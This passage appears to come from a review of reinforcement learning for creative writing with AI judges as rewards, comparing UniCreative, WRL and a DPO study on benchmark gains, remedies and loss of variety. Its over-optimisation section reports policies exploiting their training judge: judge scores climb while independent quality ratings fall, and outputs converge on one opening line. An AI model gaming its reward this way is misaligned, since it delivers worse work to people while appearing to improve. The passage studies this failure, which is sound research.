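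Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained a judge on LitBench's pairs and on 6,000 examples of Chinese greetings. It writes criteria for each request, such as a plot twist for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card, and then picks between two responses. During training, the policy writes six responses to a request. The reward for each has three parts:

- 2 points if the judge prefers it to another of the six, and −2 if it doesn't.
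- A penalty of 5 points for the wrong format. Long pieces must begin with a plan, and short ones must not.
- A penalty of up to 5 points for a long piece that is too short or a short piece that is too long.

The penalties can outweigh the judge's verdict. A response in the wrong format gets −3 even if it wins its comparison, which is worse than the −2 for a response that loses in the right format. So the policy has to learn the format before its writing can decide the reward. Wei and colleagues call the policy's skill at deciding when to plan an emergent ability, but the term seems odd because the reward enforces that skill directly.

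Ren and colleagues used their requirement-based reward model to train five policies with GRPO, in a framework they call WRL.

| Policy | Training | WritingBench before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Wei and colleagues | 77.1 | 82.4 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Wei and colleagues | 71.4 | 77.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Wei and colleagues | 63.1 | 73.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ren and colleagues | 57.0 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
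| Distill-Qwen 14B | Ren and colleagues | 60.7 | 66.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ren and colleagues | 44.6 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ren and colleagues | 47.0 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ren and colleagues | 74.9 | 76.2 | 1.3 |

The smallest gains may be noise. Wei and colleagues list Qwen3 8B in thinking mode twice, with a score of 75.6 among the published models and 77.1 as their own starting point. If a change of set-up can move the same model's score by 1.5 points, a gain of 1.3 is weak evidence of improvement. Most of the other gains are too large to explain this way.

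It is harder to say whether readers would see better prose, because a model awarded all these points. The WritingBench score also includes format and length requirements, and both projects rewarded the policy for meeting such requirements. With Qwen2.5 7B, the score for meeting length requirements rose by 11.7 points, while the overall score for literature and art rose by 6.0. Wei and colleagues also used WritingBench's method to create some of their training requests, so their policies were trained on similar tasks. One result in their favour is that their 8-billion-parameter policy improved most in literature and art, by 7.1 points.

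On another automatic test, training with WRL improved some qualities and worsened others. Distill-Qwen 14B gained 6.3 points for breadth and depth but lost 1.7 for coherence and 1.5 for clarity, though its total rose slightly. A reward for covering every requirement could easily have this effect, since a response that covers more is harder to keep coherent.

Ren and colleagues report that reward models that did better on their ranking test also trained better policies, which seems to contradict the DPO study. The different tasks may explain the conflict. It is about as easy to check whether a response includes a rhetorical question after training as before, so accuracy on such requirements should carry over better than accuracy in judging which story is more moving.

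*Writing-Zero* is an earlier project in the same line of work. Xia and colleagues write that one model writes stories and another reviews them, and that the reviews supply the reward with little human supervision.

### Over-optimisation and the remedies tried

The DPO study contains a clear case of over-optimisation. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size reached its highest Gold rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460 its Gold rating had fallen to 501, while its rating from the training judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,971. These ratings imply that the training judge would pick the step-460 stories over the step-320 stories 72% of the time, and Gold would do so 15% of the time.

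Some of the fall is an artefact of measuring from step 320, which was chosen because it had the highest Gold score. But the drop of 300 points is larger than the differences between neighbouring snapshots would explain. A developer tracking only the training judge's scores would have seen steady improvement.

The problem would be even harder to see in *UniCreative*'s reward. Each response is compared with others from the same policy, so wins and losses balance on average. The judge's part of the reward therefore stays near zero whether the writing improves, stalls or gets worse, and only an outside evaluation can show which is happening.

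Researchers have tried several remedies:

**Stopping early.** Across the eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, and those trained by direct judges lost 60. Keeping the best snapshot avoids the loss, but finding it requires a second judge that doesn't share the first one's faults. Training may also need to stop earlier for larger policies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end.

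A judge can usefully be larger than the policy it trains. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge produced the highest Gold ratings. The benefit of a larger judge levelled off for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion version did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point, which should in theory protect against over-optimisation. When Raychev and colleagues tried five values with a direct judge, the loosest setting did best. Peak Gold ratings were about 378 at a β of 0.1 and 1,122 at 0.002. The strict setting mostly prevented the policy from learning during these runs, but they lasted only 260 steps, and a loosely held policy might decline later.

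Penalising a known shortcut works when a program can measure the fault. Wei and colleagues added length penalties after seeing policies drift towards writing too little in long pieces and too much in short ones. A developer can't write a similar penalty for sentimentality without first building a judge that recognises it, which is the original problem.

Wei and colleagues argue that a judge that compares two responses against criteria for the request is harder to exploit than a model that gives each response a single score, which may just reward length. This is plausible, but they don't train the same policy with both kinds of reward. In the DPO study, over-optimisation still occurred even though it used comparisons throughout.

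Best-of-N selection is a milder alternative to training because all the drafts come from an unchanged language model. At worst, the reward model picks the draft it overrates most, but it can't train the language model to produce more like it. However, selection requires N drafts for every finished text, whereas a trained model needs only one. None of the three selection studies reports how human preference changes as N grows, so we don't know whether adding drafts eventually makes the chosen text worse and, if so, at what N.

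### Loss of variety

Raychev and colleagues looked at the highly rated stories and found that 94% of those from one policy's highest-rated snapshot shared the same opening line. The policy had 4 billion parameters and was trained with a direct judge of the same size. The policy also repeated lines more often than the matching policy trained with a reasoning judge, although the researchers saw styles converge with both kinds of judge.

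A pairwise reward does not prevent a policy from opening every story the same way. The judge compares two stories for one prompt, without access to the policy's other stories. If a particular opening line helps a story win, training pushes the policy to use it everywhere. Once both stories in every pair begin with that line, it no longer affects the verdict, so the reward puts no pressure on the policy to drop it.

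A model can repeat itself in this way and still get high ratings because each comparison is made without regard to its other stories. A reader who asks for one story may be happy with it, but one who asks for ten will notice the repetition at once, as will an editor who receives submissions from many users of the same model.

The other training projects give little evidence of how common the problem is. Wei and colleagues chose their test of Chinese greetings partly to check that training preserved variety, but they report the share of greetings rated excellent, which rose from 68.0% to 93.6% for the largest policy. A policy could reach 93.6% by producing small variations on one excellent greeting. The WRL benchmark scores also measure each response separately.

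Variety is much easier to measure than quality. A program can count shared openings and repeated phrases across a few hundred outputs, before and after training, without anyone judging which story is better. Rewarding variety is harder, because the judge would have to score many outputs together, and a policy can also produce varied outputs by writing erratically. Researchers who report a higher win rate could at least publish these counts with it.
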